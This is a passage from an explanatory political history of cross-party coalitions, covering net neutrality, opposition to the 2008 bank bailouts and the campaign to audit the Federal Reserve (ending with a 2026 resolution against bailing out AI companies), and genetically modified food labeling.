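The FCC adopted Title II rules in February 2015, again by three votes to two. After Trump took office, a new Republican majority repealed them in December 2017 by the same margin. The Senate then voted to overturn the repeal, using a procedure that lets Congress reverse recent regulations without a filibuster. Three Republicans, Susan Collins, John Kennedy and Lisa Murkowski, joined all 49 members of the Democratic caucus. In the House, a discharge petition to force a vote fell well short of the signatures it needed. In 2019 a Democratic House passed a bill to restore the rules, but the Republican Senate never voted on it.

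Courts upheld both the 2015 rules and their repeal. Under a doctrine called *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, even if the agency had previously read it differently. In April 2024 the FCC, now with a Democratic majority, restored net neutrality in another 3–2 vote. The Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine two months later.

On January 2, 2025, a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit struck down the restored rules. The judges decided for themselves what the 1996 law meant and concluded that broadband providers offer an information service, because they let customers acquire, store and use data. The full court declined to rehear the case in March, and in August the rules' supporters decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *In re*. Unless another court disagrees, a future Democratic FCC can't bring the rules back, and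 supporters need a new law, which in practice means 60 votes in the Senate.

### What Republican voters thought

Polls over these years usually found that Republican voters liked net neutrality once somebody explained it. In a September 2006 survey by the Glover Park Group and Public Opinion Strategies, only 7 percent of respondents had seen or heard anything about it.

In a University of Delaware poll of about 900 adults, published in November 2014, 85 percent of Republicans opposed letting internet providers charge some websites or streaming services extra for faster speeds. The share of Democrats opposed was slightly lower. The question did not mention Obama, the FCC or Title II.

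The figure supporters cited most came from a December 2017 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, in which 75 percent of Republicans opposed the repeal. The 1,077 registered voters surveyed read a short briefing and arguments from both sides before answering. But the question described the repeal as letting providers block some websites and charge extra for others, as long as they disclosed it. The repeal would have allowed this, but most providers said they had no such plans, so some respondents may have been rejecting something they were unlikely to see.

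A Morning Consult and Politico poll a few weeks earlier gave respondents only a brief definition of net neutrality. Just over half of Republicans supported the rules, about the same as Democrats, and many people in both parties had no opinion. This poll is probably the better guide to what legislators would have heard from their voters. It still shows a wide gap between Republican voters and Republicans in Congress, nearly all of whom opposed the FCC's rules. But none of these polls shows that Republican voters wanted Title II, because people can agree that a cable company shouldn't block websites without agreeing on which law should stop it.

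### Why the parties divided

Party cues changed many Republicans' stated views in the experiments described earlier, but they explain less here than Cruz's remark suggests. Legislators had split before any president made the issue prominent, and Republican voters mostly did not follow their leaders afterward. Most of those voters probably never noticed the dispute. Cues may have mattered more to organized groups, whose members and rivals did notice. Gun Owners of America left the coalition under a Democratic president, after a conservative blog told its readers which side to take.

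The providers began lobbying early enough to have influenced the first votes. According to Hart, executives in the phone and equipment industries gave mainly to Republicans. But donors often support politicians who already agree with them, and the companies courted Democrats too. Bobby Rush, a Chicago Democrat, co-sponsored the 2006 telecommunications bill after SBC's charitable foundation gave $1 million to a community center he had founded. He said competition would lower cable prices for his constituents. Money was probably not the main cause of the party split, since the providers had lost every Democratic senator by 2011.

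A sincere dispute over regulation fits the Republican record better. Most Republicans opposed net neutrality in every form that reached a vote, including the 2010 rules, which didn't rely on Title II, so Title II can't have been their only objection. It did strengthen their opposition, because it gives the FCC power over prices. The commission promised in 2015 and 2024 not to use most of that power, but a later commission could have reversed that decision. By 2017 many conservatives were also more worried about censorship by social media companies than by cable companies.

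The one chance to learn whether Title II was the real obstacle came in January 2015, when two Republican committee chairs, John Thune and Fred Upton, drafted a bill that would have banned blocking, slowing and paid priority but barred the FCC from using Title II or writing further rules. Upton had sponsored the telecommunications bill that Wyden blocked in 2006. Democrats saw the new bill as a weaker substitute, offered only because the FCC was about to act, and it never passed. The draft suggests that some Republicans could accept the basic protections, though they would probably have had less reason to offer them without the threat of Title II.

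The most likely explanation is that the Republican Party's existing dislike of regulation, along with the providers, kept most Republicans out from the start. The coalition had won over a few conservative organizations but very few conservative legislators. When Democrats adopted the cause and the remedy became Title II, those organizations had little support in their own party for staying.

### The states and the federal grant

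In March 2018 Washington became the first state to pass its own net neutrality law after the federal repeal. Its House passed the bill 93 to 5, with Republican legislators supporting protections that their party opposed in Congress. California passed a stronger law that year, which bars providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic and from charging websites to deliver it. In 2019, after Verizon had slowed firefighters' connections during a wildfire, California passed another law to protect emergency workers' connections.

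The federal repeal made these state laws easier to defend. The FCC had tried to override them, but an appeals court ruled in 2019 that the commission could not impose a blanket preemption on the states because it had given up its Title II authority over broadband. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*, the Sixth Circuit's decision also left the state laws in effect.

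The Trump administration has since tried to limit state net neutrality laws through conditions on federal grants. Congress created a $42 billion program in 2021 to extend broadband to places without it. In November 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, added a term known as Condition 50. It restricts states from enforcing net neutrality and price rules against providers that take the money, and can cover those providers' service outside the areas the grant pays for (Keith 2026, *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*). The restriction lasts 14 years, according to Dayen (2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*).

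California was the last state to accept its share, about $1.4 billion. The advocacy group Public Knowledge estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040 (Johnson 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). On November 3, 2026, the state took the money but told the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override its laws. Two days later, the administration had not changed its position (Neenan 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

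UA.News' *California accepts $1.42 billion with reservations over state laws*, which summarizes reporting by Ars Technica, says the agency replied that the grant terms are the whole contract and that California's letter is not part of it. The state says it won't sign agreements with the providers until it and the agency agree on what the condition means, and it may sue. In the meantime, the money can't be used to start connecting the roughly 270,000 locations it is supposed to serve.

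## Opposition to bank bailouts and the Federal Reserve after 2008

On September 29, 2008, the House rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system by 228 votes to 205. President Bush, the leaders of both parties and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had all asked for the bill. More than two-thirds of Republicans (133) and 40 percent of Democrats (95) voted against it (PBS News Hour, 2008). Net neutrality, by contrast, got very few votes from House Republicans.

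### The two votes on the rescue

The bill let the government buy bad assets, mostly mortgage-backed securities, from banks so that the banks could lend again. Members of Congress on the left and right shared some complaints. In ThinkAdvisor's *Asset Repurchase Measure Fails* (2008), opponents called the plan too expensive, designed behind closed doors and likely to fail. Their other objections differed. MPR News' *House rejects bailout plan* (2008) quotes Lloyd Doggett, a liberal Texas Democrat, who compared the bill to the Iraq war and the Patriot Act because it was "fueled on fear." Jeb Hensarling, a conservative Texas Republican, said it put the country on "the slippery slope to socialism." The left also cared much more than the right that the bill did not require the government to prevent foreclosures.

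Both ideology and fear of losing their seats influenced members' votes. The election was five weeks away, and constituents had sent Congress thousands of angry calls and emails. Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight counted 38 members in close races, and 30 of them voted no. The other members split almost evenly, with 197 in favor and 198 against.

Stocks plunged that day. The Senate then attached the rescue to another bill, raised the limit on federal deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000, and added tax cuts. One tax cut, listed in Vote Smart's *See How Your Politicians Voted*, raised the alternative minimum tax exemption for married couples from $66,250 to $69,950. The House passed the new version on October 3 by 263 to 171. It gained 32 Democratic and 26 Republican votes over the first version, but Republicans still opposed it by 108 to 91 (ProPublica's *House Vote 681*). The market fell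 and the Senate added the tax cuts in the same week, so it's hard to say which changed more votes.

Congress had kept the power to block the last $350 billion, half of the money, but both chambers had to disapprove its release, and the president could veto their disapproval. In January 2009 the Senate voted 52 to 42 against blocking it, so the House's 270 to 155 vote to block it a week later had no effect.

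### What the Treasury and the Federal Reserve did

The Treasury soon dropped its plan to buy mortgage securities and used much of the money to buy shares in banks, and later to rescue General Motors and Chrysler. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Government Interventions in Response to the Financial Crisis* (2014) describes the large lending and guarantee programs that the Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the agency that insures bank deposits ran separately during the same period.

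In a typical Fed program, a firm borrowed cash with securities as collateral and repaid it with interest. The Fed normally lends to banks. In 2008 it also lent directly to Wall Street firms that were not banks, which it had not done since the Great Depression, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Turmoil*. The Fed's balance sheet had grown by $1.4 trillion when it peaked in December 2008.

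Congress had publicly debated the Treasury's $700 billion bailout, but it never voted on the Fed's loans, and the Fed would not name the recipients of most of them. Fed officials worried that depositors and lenders would pull their money from any bank known to have needed help. People who disagreed about nearly everything else in finance could agree that the Fed should release the names.

### The campaign to audit the Fed

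Ron Paul, a libertarian Republican from Texas, wanted to abolish the Fed. In February 2009 he introduced a bill to let the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, audit the Fed more fully. The GAO could already audit some of the Fed's work, but a 1978 law barred it from reviewing interest-rate decisions, lending to banks and dealings with foreign central banks. About 320 members of Congress cosponsored the bill.

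Alan Grayson, a liberal from Florida, became Paul's main Democratic partner. That November, Melvin Watt, a North Carolina Democrat, offered the House Financial Services Committee a version that kept more of the old limits. The committee replaced it with the Paul–Grayson text over the objection of its chairman, Barney Frank. The House then passed a financial reform bill that, as the Congressional Research Service noted, removed most restrictions on GAO audits and required the Fed to name its borrowers after a delay. Every Republican who voted, including Paul, opposed the bill because of its other regulations.

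| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2009 | House committee: adopt the Paul–Grayson audit | Passed, 43–26 |
| May 6, 2010 | Senate: cap the size of the largest banks | Failed, 33–61 |
| May 11, 2010 | Senate: audit the emergency loans once | Passed, 96–0 |
| May 11, 2010 | Senate: allow broader audits, as in the House | Failed, 37–62 |
| June 30, 2010 | House: send the final bill back to add the broader audit | Failed, 198–229 |
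| July 25, 2012 | House: allow broader audits | Passed, 327–98 |
| September 17, 2014 | House: allow broader audits | Passed, 333–92 |
| January 12, 2016 | Senate: begin debate on broader audits (60 votes needed) | Failed, 53–44 |

Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, had sponsored the Senate version of Paul's bill. The Fed and the Obama administration objected that auditing interest-rate decisions would expose the Fed to pressure from Congress, which might favor cheap credit even if it led to inflation later. Sanders narrowed his amendment to a single audit of the emergency loans and a requirement to publish the borrowers' names, and it passed unanimously. David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, offered the broader text the same day, and the Senate rejected it.

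Some of Paul's allies accused Sanders of selling out. Paul, who blamed the Fed's control of money for the crisis, saw the amendment as a weaker substitute because it did not cover monetary policy. Sanders mainly wanted to know which banks had received public money, and the amendment gave him that information. The narrower audit became law in July 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, along with permanent rules for disclosing future loans.

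The June 30 vote showed that some of the earlier support was shallow. The audit bill had about 320 cosponsors, enough to pass the House easily, but only 198 members voted to restore its language. Well over a hundred cosponsors must have declined, nearly all of them Democrats. They had a reason unrelated to the audit, since restoring the language meant sending back their party's biggest financial reform in decades and putting it at risk. But when the two conflicted, they put their party's bill ahead of the left-right effort to audit the Fed.

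### Where the $16 trillion came from

The Fed published the borrowers' names on December 1, 2010, and the GAO's audit came out in July 2011. Sanders's office announced that the Fed had provided more than $16 trillion in financial assistance, a figure the Fed's critics on the left and right still repeat.

The number does appear in the audit, GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011), where it is $16,115 billion. But it adds up every loan in the Fed's broad lending programs, however short. If a firm borrowed $10 billion overnight and renewed the loan daily for 30 business days, the total would count $300 billion, even though the firm never owed more than $10 billion. The same amount borrowed in a single one-month loan would count as $10 billion.

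The GAO therefore gave a second total that allows for the length of each loan:

adjusted amount = amount of the loan × days outstanding ÷ 365

When each loan is weighted by its length in years, a $10 billion loan for 30 days counts as about $0.8 billion, and the total falls to $1,139 billion. The change is greatest for the program that made overnight loans to Wall Street securities dealers, which accounts for $8,951 billion of the unweighted total, more than half, but only $35 billion of the weighted one. The dealers never owed more than $130 billion under the program at any one time.

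Neither total measures what taxpayers lost. The GAO found that the closed programs had lost no money, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which ran most of them, expected no losses on the rest. Loans outstanding peaked at just over $1 trillion. Even the $16 trillion total omits some assistance, including the dollars the Fed sent to foreign central banks and its special loans to the insurer AIG. A repaid loan can still be a large favor if nobody else would have made it, which was the critics' better argument.

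They could also use other findings from the audit. The New York Fed had awarded eight of its ten largest emergency contracts without competition. Its ethics rules did not specifically prohibit employees from investing in some of the nonbank firms it was helping. About 65 percent of the loans in one large program went to the American branches and subsidiaries of foreign banks. The GAO found no sign of systematic favoritism in the lending it checked and made seven recommendations, which the Fed agreed to consider. The audit was a useful result for a left-right coalition, but a modest one compared with Paul's aim of abolishing the Fed.

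### Caps on banks and the derivatives fight

In May 2010, two Democratic senators, Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Ted Kaufman of Delaware, proposed capping the size of banks, a much bigger step than requiring disclosure. Their proposal would have limited a bank's non-deposit borrowing to 2 percent of GDP, forcing the largest banks to shrink. Only three Republicans, Tom Coburn, John Ensign and Richard Shelby, voted for it. The Obama administration opposed it, and many Democrats voted against it, including Chris Dodd, the Banking Committee chairman.

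Brown later worked with Vitter. In March 2013 the Senate voted 99 to 0 for their nonbinding amendment against government subsidies for the largest banks. A month later they introduced a bill that would have made those banks fund much more of their business with shareholders' money. The Senate never voted on it.

In December 2014 the two wings opposed the same spending bill and lost. Dodd-Frank required banks to move some of their trading in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets, into separate affiliates without insured deposits. If the trades failed, the government would have less reason to rescue the bank. House negotiators added a repeal of most of this rule to the must-pass $1.1 trillion bill. The repeal came from an earlier bill, much of which Citigroup's lobbyists had written, according to The New York Times.

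Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the campaign to remove the derivatives repeal from the spending bill, and Vitter joined her. The House passed the bill 219 to 206, with 139 Democrats and 67 Republicans opposed, and the Senate passed it 56 to 40. Most of the Republican opponents were protesting that the bill did nothing to stop President Obama from protecting millions of immigrants from deportation. Political Wire's *New Governing Coalition Emerges* (2014) quotes Roll Call's judgment that the hard right and the hard left were "ultimately powerless" to stop the bill. The 206 House opponents were a potential blocking coalition, but removing the repeal would not have satisfied most of the Republicans among them.

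### The Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street

By then each side had its own movement. In February 2009 Rick Santelli, a television commentator, called from the floor of a Chicago exchange for a "tea party." He was angry about Obama's plan to help homeowners with their mortgages, which he said would reward "losers." Occupy Wall Street began in a New York park in September 2011 and accused the banks of taking public money while other people lost their homes and jobs.

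For *The Tea Party and the Remaking of Republican Conservatism* (2012), the political scientists Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson drew on interviews and visits to local groups. Tea Party members defended Social Security and Medicare, which they felt they had earned through work, and resented spending on people they considered freeloaders. National organizations such as FreedomWorks, which helped promote the movement, wanted less regulation of business and cuts to both programs.

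In a New York Times/CBS News poll in April 2010, Tea Party supporters said they were angry mainly about the new health care law, government spending and not feeling represented in Washington. They blamed Congress more than Wall Street for the state of the economy. The sociologists Ruth Milkman, Stephanie Luce and Penny Lewis surveyed people at an Occupy march in New York in May 2012, and inequality was the concern people raised most often. Occupy declined to issue an official list of demands, but its supporters mostly wanted the government to tax the rich and control the banks.

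The Tea Party and Occupy both hated the bailouts, but the Tea Party mainly blamed the government that paid for them, while Occupy mainly blamed the banks that received them. Commentators often say the two movements had a common target but no common program, which overstates how much they agreed on the target. In a Pew Research Center survey in October 2011, 39 percent of Americans supported Occupy and 32 percent supported the Tea Party, but only about one in ten supported both, which is roughly the share to expect if the two opinions were unrelated.

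Paul, Grayson and Sanders could agree on auditing the Federal Reserve because disclosure doesn't commit anyone to a remedy. Brown and Vitter agreed on a remedy too, but none of these partnerships had a joint organization behind it. The Tea Party punished Republicans for supporting the rescue but didn't ask them to regulate banks afterward. In May 2010 Utah Republicans denied Senator Bob Bennett renomination while some delegates chanted "TARP," the initials of the Troubled Asset Relief Program. Mike Lee won the seat and later became one of the Senate's holdouts on surveillance.

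Many voters also wrongly attributed the bank rescue to the Democratic administration. Pew found in July 2010 that 47 percent of Americans thought it had become law under Obama, while only 34 percent knew it had done so under Bush.

### From the last audit vote to Trump

The audit did better with House Democrats than the bank cap had done with Senate Republicans. It won 89 Democratic votes in 2012 and 106 in 2014, but both times House Democrats could expect the Democratic Senate to ignore the bill. When the Senate voted on Rand Paul's version in January 2016, Republicans controlled the chamber and the vote had consequences. In the Democratic caucus, only Sanders and Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin supported it, and Warren, one of the banks' fiercest critics, voted no.

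Donald Trump endorsed an audit of the Federal Reserve during his 2016 campaign. That year both party platforms promised to bring back some form of the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that had separated ordinary banking from investment banking. After the election, Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, but Congress enacted neither measure. A House committee approved Thomas Massie's audit bill in 2017, but it never reached the floor, and Trump's Treasury secretary told senators that the administration opposed breaking up the banks.

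In 2018 Congress loosened Dodd-Frank. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets had automatically faced stricter supervision, and the new law raised that threshold to $250 billion. It passed the Senate 67 to 31 and the House 258 to 159, with support from 17 members of the Democratic caucus in the Senate and 33 House Democrats. Walter Jones of North Carolina was the only Republican in either chamber to vote no. Many Republicans said they were helping community banks, which had complained about the cost of the rules. But the near-unanimous Republican support suggests that conservative anger at Wall Street had not become a lasting demand for tougher regulation.

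The next large rescue came in March 2020, when the pandemic disrupted financial markets. Congress set aside $454 billion to support new Fed lending, in a bill that also sent money to households and the unemployed. The Senate passed it 96 to 0, with Sanders in favor. Massie tried to force a recorded vote in the House, but his colleagues refused. Help for workers made the bill much easier for the left to accept than the 2008 rescue, and few members wanted to delay it during an emergency.

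Distrust of the Fed persisted on the right and later contributed to the demand for a ban on a central bank digital currency. In Trump's second term, the main dispute became whether the president could control the Fed. Trump wanted lower interest rates. In August 2025 he announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, after Bill Pulte accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denied. She sued, and the Supreme Court heard the case in January 2026. That month Fed chair Jerome Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened a criminal indictment over his testimony about a building renovation. Powell called this a pretext for pressure on interest rates.

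Warren, who had long criticized Powell's approach to regulating banks, defended the Fed's independence. Some Republicans did too, including Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who said he would oppose any new Fed nominee until the Powell matter was settled. An audit is very different from an attempt to fire a board member, but opponents of the audit had always warned about political pressure on interest rates. Trump's campaign against the Fed made that warning more persuasive, particularly to Democrats who might once have joined Ron Paul in supporting an audit.

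### The 2026 resolution against AI bailouts

On October 29, 2026, House Democrats revived the anti-bailout cause with a nonbinding resolution about AI companies, which had borrowed heavily to build data centers. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee, introduced it. It says Congress must refuse extra money or special regulatory help to companies and financial institutions facing collapse because of trouble in the AI market, and must help the Americans who are harmed.

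The Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) names 11 sponsors besides Casar and Waters, all of them Democrats. They include Pramila Jayapal and Brad Sherman, a California representative who had been a leading Democratic opponent of the 2008 rescue.

Some conservatives liked the idea. A day later, Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) argued that investors are more careful when they don't expect a rescue, and urged Republicans to adopt the same position. Like Hensarling in 2008, it argued that a company that cannot fail has little reason to be careful. It also objected to the government owning shares in AI companies, because an owner would be reluctant to let them go bankrupt.

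The wording makes it harder for Republicans to sign. The draft submitted to the House of Representatives (2026) blames the 2008 crisis on "years of zealous deregulation." It also accuses the Trump administration of conflicts of interest and of failing to supervise AI companies' debts, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. A Republican who opposes bailouts would also have to endorse the left's explanation of the 2008 crisis and criticize a president of the same party. The sponsors introduced it five days before an election, when they had little reason to soften it.

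Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, planned to introduce a Senate version after Thanksgiving and would be the first senator to offer one, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Casar wants the House to vote early in the next Congress to get every member on record. The new Democratic majority, which Lau and colleagues put at 259 seats or more, could pass the resolution without Republican votes. The sponsors would need those votes only for a binding law, which could face a Senate filibuster and Trump's veto.

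## Labels for genetically modified food

The campaign to label genetically modified food made large companies change their packaging, whereas opponents of the bank bailouts rarely forced a bank to change anything. The companies acted after Vermont passed a law in 2014 that they could not easily avoid. Congress replaced Vermont's law with a weaker national one in July 2016. The state campaigns and the federal law both came under Barack Obama, so the labeling coalition faced no change of party in the White House before its demand was settled. Some of its leaders later campaigned against pesticide makers as supporters of a movement allied with Donald Trump.

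### What campaigners wanted on the package

Genetically modified crops have DNA that scientists altered in a laboratory, usually so that the plant survives a weedkiller or makes its own insecticide. By 2013 they accounted for 93 percent of American soybeans and 97 percent of sugar beets, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Mandatory Labeling of Genetically Engineered Food Measure, Initiative 522 (2013)*. No federal law at the time required companies to label food made from these crops.

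California's Proposition 37, on the ballot in November 2012, would have required the words "Genetically Engineered" on raw produce and "Partially Produced with Genetic Engineering" on processed food. Companies would not have had to name the modified ingredient. The text, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 37, Mandatory Labeling of Genetically Engineered Food Initiative (2012)*, exempted restaurant meals, alcohol, certified organic food, and meat and milk from animals that had eaten modified feed.

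Supporters had different reasons for wanting the label. Consumer groups argued that shoppers had a right to know how companies made their food. Others distrusted Monsanto, the largest seller of modified seed. The California campaign reminded voters that some of its opponents had misled the public about pesticides. The state's measure also said that, without labels, people could unknowingly break religious or dietary rules. In eastern Washington, more than 2,600 people signed a petition from wheat farmers who feared foreign buyers would reject their crop if modified wheat reached the market.

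Organic companies also had a commercial interest, which makes them Yandle's "bootleggers". Organic farmers can't use modified seed, so labels on modified food would send worried shoppers to organic products. Proposition 37 would also have stopped companies from calling modified food "natural", which helped cheaper brands compete with organic ones. Nature's Path, Clif Bar and Amy's Kitchen helped pay for the campaign, according to Indiana Public Media's *Proposition 37 Defeated In California* (2019). But some of these businesses seem to have believed in the cause. David Bronner, whose soap company was the largest donor in Washington State, called labeling a first step against corporate control of seeds.

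### The argument over safety

Scientists broadly agree that the modified crops now on sale are as safe to eat as conventional ones. The National Academies reviewed some 900 studies in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence of greater risk to health. Kolodinsky notes in *Mandatory Labels With Simple Disclosures Reduced Fears of GE Foods in Vermont* that scientific organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, opposed mandatory labels. They worried mainly that shoppers would read a label as a warning.

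Advocates answered that a label doesn't have to signal danger. Marion Nestle, a nutrition professor at New York University, pointed out that the government already required phrases such as "made from concentrate" and "previously frozen", which describe how a company handled the food. Someone could accept that modified corn is safe and still prefer not to buy it from Monsanto.

However, the campaigns did not always keep the two arguments separate. Proposition 37 included the claim that genetic engineering could raise the level of toxins in food, and its supporters mentioned allergies in the voter guide. Polls that found enormous support for labels are also weaker evidence than they seem. When the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk asked Americans in 2015 about mandatory labels for food containing DNA, about 80 percent were in favor, even though nearly all food contains DNA.

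### Two defeats at the ballot box

The labeling measures in California and Washington both started far ahead and lost narrowly. The fundraising figure for Washington is the total reported a few days before the vote.

| Measure | Support in September | Final vote in favor | Raised by supporters | Raised by opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Proposition 37, 2012 | 61% | 48.6% | $8.7 million | $45.6 million |
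| Washington Initiative 522, 2013 | About 66% | 48.9% | $8.4 million | $22.0 million |

Monsanto, DuPont and large food companies such as PepsiCo paid for most of the opposition. Washington State residents gave the opposition only $550, while about 15,000 of them gave to the supporters, according to Food Safety News (2013). The opposition argued in its advertisements that labels would add hundreds of dollars a year to a family's grocery bill, invite lawsuits against farmers and grocers, and leave out too many foods to be useful. The advertisements mostly avoided the question of whether people had a right to know.

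The complaint about lawsuits had some basis, since Proposition 37 let anyone sue over a missing label without showing harm. Many California newspapers opposed the measure for that reason, including some that liked the idea of labels.

Support in California fell quickly in October. Polling by the California Business Roundtable found 48 percent in favor and 40 percent against in the second week, and 39 percent in favor and 50 percent against in the last. In Washington, support dropped by 20 points between early September and mid-October, according to *Washington voters turn down GMO labeling* (2013), and a poll published on October 21 showed labeling ahead by only 46 percent to 42. Stacy Malkan, an organizer in California, said in WGBH's *California rejects labeling of genetically modified food; supporters vow to fight on* (2012) that her side couldn't afford enough television time to reply.

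Both elections were close, so the advertising probably decided them. But ballot measures often lose support as voters hear objections for the first time, so some of the decline might have happened even if opponents had spent less. California's nuclear freeze measure also finished well below the freeze's support in national polls, even though its supporters had money to advertise.

The vote varied by geography and, to some extent, by party. In Adams County, a farming area in eastern Washington, 80 percent voted no, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *Initiative to the Legislature 522 Concerns labeling of genetically-engineered foods* (2013). A Democratic state senator, Maralyn Chase, and a Republican state representative, Cary Condotta, led the Washington campaign together, and a former chairman of the state Republican Party endorsed it. But the party opposed the measure, and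 nearly all the officeholders who supported it were Democrats.

### How Vermont changed the companies' incentives

Vermont's legislature passed a labeling law in April 2014, by 28 votes to 2 in the Senate and 114 to 30 in the House, so the industry had no statewide vote to advertise against. Connecticut and Maine had already passed labeling laws, but those would take effect only if other states passed similar ones. Vermont's had no such condition and would apply from July 1, 2016, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each product. Food manufacturers sued, and in 2015 a federal judge refused to block the law.

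Vermont has fewer people than most large American cities, but a national food company had no cheap way to comply with its labeling law in that state alone. Distributors ship from warehouses that serve several states, so a company would have to keep separate boxes for Vermont and make sure the right ones arrived. Its other options were to label its food everywhere, change its recipes or stop selling in the state. Laws with different wording in other states would make the problem worse. Most companies had wanted no mandatory label, but some now preferred a single national rule to a different one in each state.

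The industry first asked Congress to override the state laws without requiring a label in their place. In July 2015 the House passed such a bill 275 to 150, with 45 Democrats in favor and 12 Republicans against. Its sponsor was Mike Pompeo, the Kansas Republican who had offered the alternative to the Amash–Conyers surveillance amendment. In March 2016 a similar bill got 48 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

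Campbell Soup had broken with the rest of the industry that January by endorsing a mandatory national label. Two days after the Senate vote, General Mills announced that it would label its products nationwide, because labeling them only for Vermont would raise costs for everyone. Mars, Kellogg and ConAgra made similar announcements within days. The campaigners had lost two expensive elections, but Vermont's law had led major food companies to adopt labels nationwide.

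### The 2016 deal

In June 2016 the leaders of the Senate Agriculture Committee, Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, announced a compromise. Companies nationwide would have to disclose modified ingredients, and states could no longer impose their own labels. Companies could use words, a symbol or a code that shoppers would scan with a phone. The Agriculture Department could audit a company's records and publish the results, but the law set no federal fines and gave the department no power to order a recall.

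The Senate passed the bill on July 7 by 63 to 30, and the House a week later by 306 to 117. Republicans held 54 seats in the Senate and 247 in the House, so at least nine members of the Senate Democratic caucus and 59 House Democrats must have voted yes. Vermont's senators, Patrick Leahy and Bernie Sanders, opposed it. Obama signed it at the end of July, about four weeks after Vermont's labels became mandatory.

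The deal split the labeling coalition. The Organic Trade Association, an industry group, supported it. The law exempted certified organic food and let organic companies advertise their products as free of modified ingredients, so it protected much of what they stood to gain from a label. The Center for Food Safety and the Organic Consumers Association, which had helped lead the state campaigns, fought the deal, and an association of organic seed growers left the Organic Trade Association over it. This fits Yandle's account fairly well, because the industry group could settle for a rule that helped its members sell food, while the consumer groups wanted plain words on every package.

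The law applied in 50 states instead of one. But it let companies comply with a scannable code instead of printing something shoppers could understand at a glance, and the code was useless to anyone without a smartphone or a good signal. The law also overrode state laws, as the food industry had asked. Consumer groups therefore saw the deal as a weaker substitute, even though it made disclosure mandatory, which Pompeo's bill had not.

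### The rule and the lawsuits

Patel and Luo recount in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* that the Agriculture Department wrote the detailed rules in 2018 and that they became fully mandatory in 2022. Labels had to use the word "bioengineered", which most shoppers had never seen, instead of "GMO" or "genetically engineered". The rules exempted restaurants, food manufacturers with annual sales under $2.5 million, and products from animals that had eaten modified feed. They also allowed up to 5 percent of an ingredient to be modified by accident.

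The largest exemption was for highly refined ingredients. California's measure had covered food "produced with" genetic engineering, but the federal law covers food that "contains" modified genetic material. Refining removes most or all of the DNA from beet sugar, corn syrup and soybean oil, which are among the most common ways Americans eat modified crops. The department decided that food did not contain modified material if a test could not find any. Food companies could reasonably say that such sugar is the same as any other, but a shopper who objected to how farmers grew the beets would still want the label.

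Retailers and consumer organizations sued in 2020. In September 2022 a federal judge in California rejected most of their claims but found the electronic disclosure rules unlawful. He left the rules in effect while the department fixed them, to avoid disrupting the food industry, according to Covington's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA's Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025).

On October 31, 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further, holding that failing to detect modified material does not show that a food contains none, according to the University of Arkansas Cooperative Extension Service's *9th Circuit Court tells USDA’s Agricultural Marketing Service to rework bioengineered food*. It also told the lower court to strike down the rules on scannable codes and text messages. The department's 2017 research had found that shoppers had trouble using the codes in stores.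 The court let the word "bioengineered" stand.

The old rules remained in effect after the ruling until the lower court issued new orders and the department wrote replacements (Haynes Boone, *USDA’s Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes*, 2025). The judges also suggested that the department might be able to exempt refined foods again under another part of the law (Hogan Lovells, *Appellate court invalidates key elements of bioengineered food disclosure standard regulations*). Campaigners were still in court over whether the law covered sugar nine years after Congress passed it.

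### What the labels did to opinion

Vermont's short experiment allowed researchers to test whether labels frighten people. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, combined surveys of Vermonters with Lusk's national surveys, for a total of more than 7,800 responses between 2014 and 2017. They compared the change in Vermont with the change elsewhere:

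effect of labels = (Vermont after − Vermont before) − (US after − US before)

After labeling, opposition to genetically modified food fell in Vermont while it kept rising nationally. Kolodinsky and Lusk subtracted the national change to remove trends that affected the whole country, such as news coverage, and estimated that the labels had reduced opposition by 19 percent. They suggested that labels give shoppers a sense of control, which makes a risk seem smaller. Lusk had worried that labels would look like warnings, but concluded that this concern was probably misplaced.

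Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018) notes that Vermonters were asked whether they supported or opposed modified food, while the national surveys asked how concerned people were. The estimate therefore assumes that answers to the two questions would have moved together without the labels. Vermont was also only one state, and its residents' opposition may have fallen partly because they had won a long political fight. Still, the study found no sign of the alarm that opponents of labels had predicted. Companies had raised almost $68 million to stop labels in California and Washington, but the labels may have made their products more acceptable.

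### From labels to pesticides

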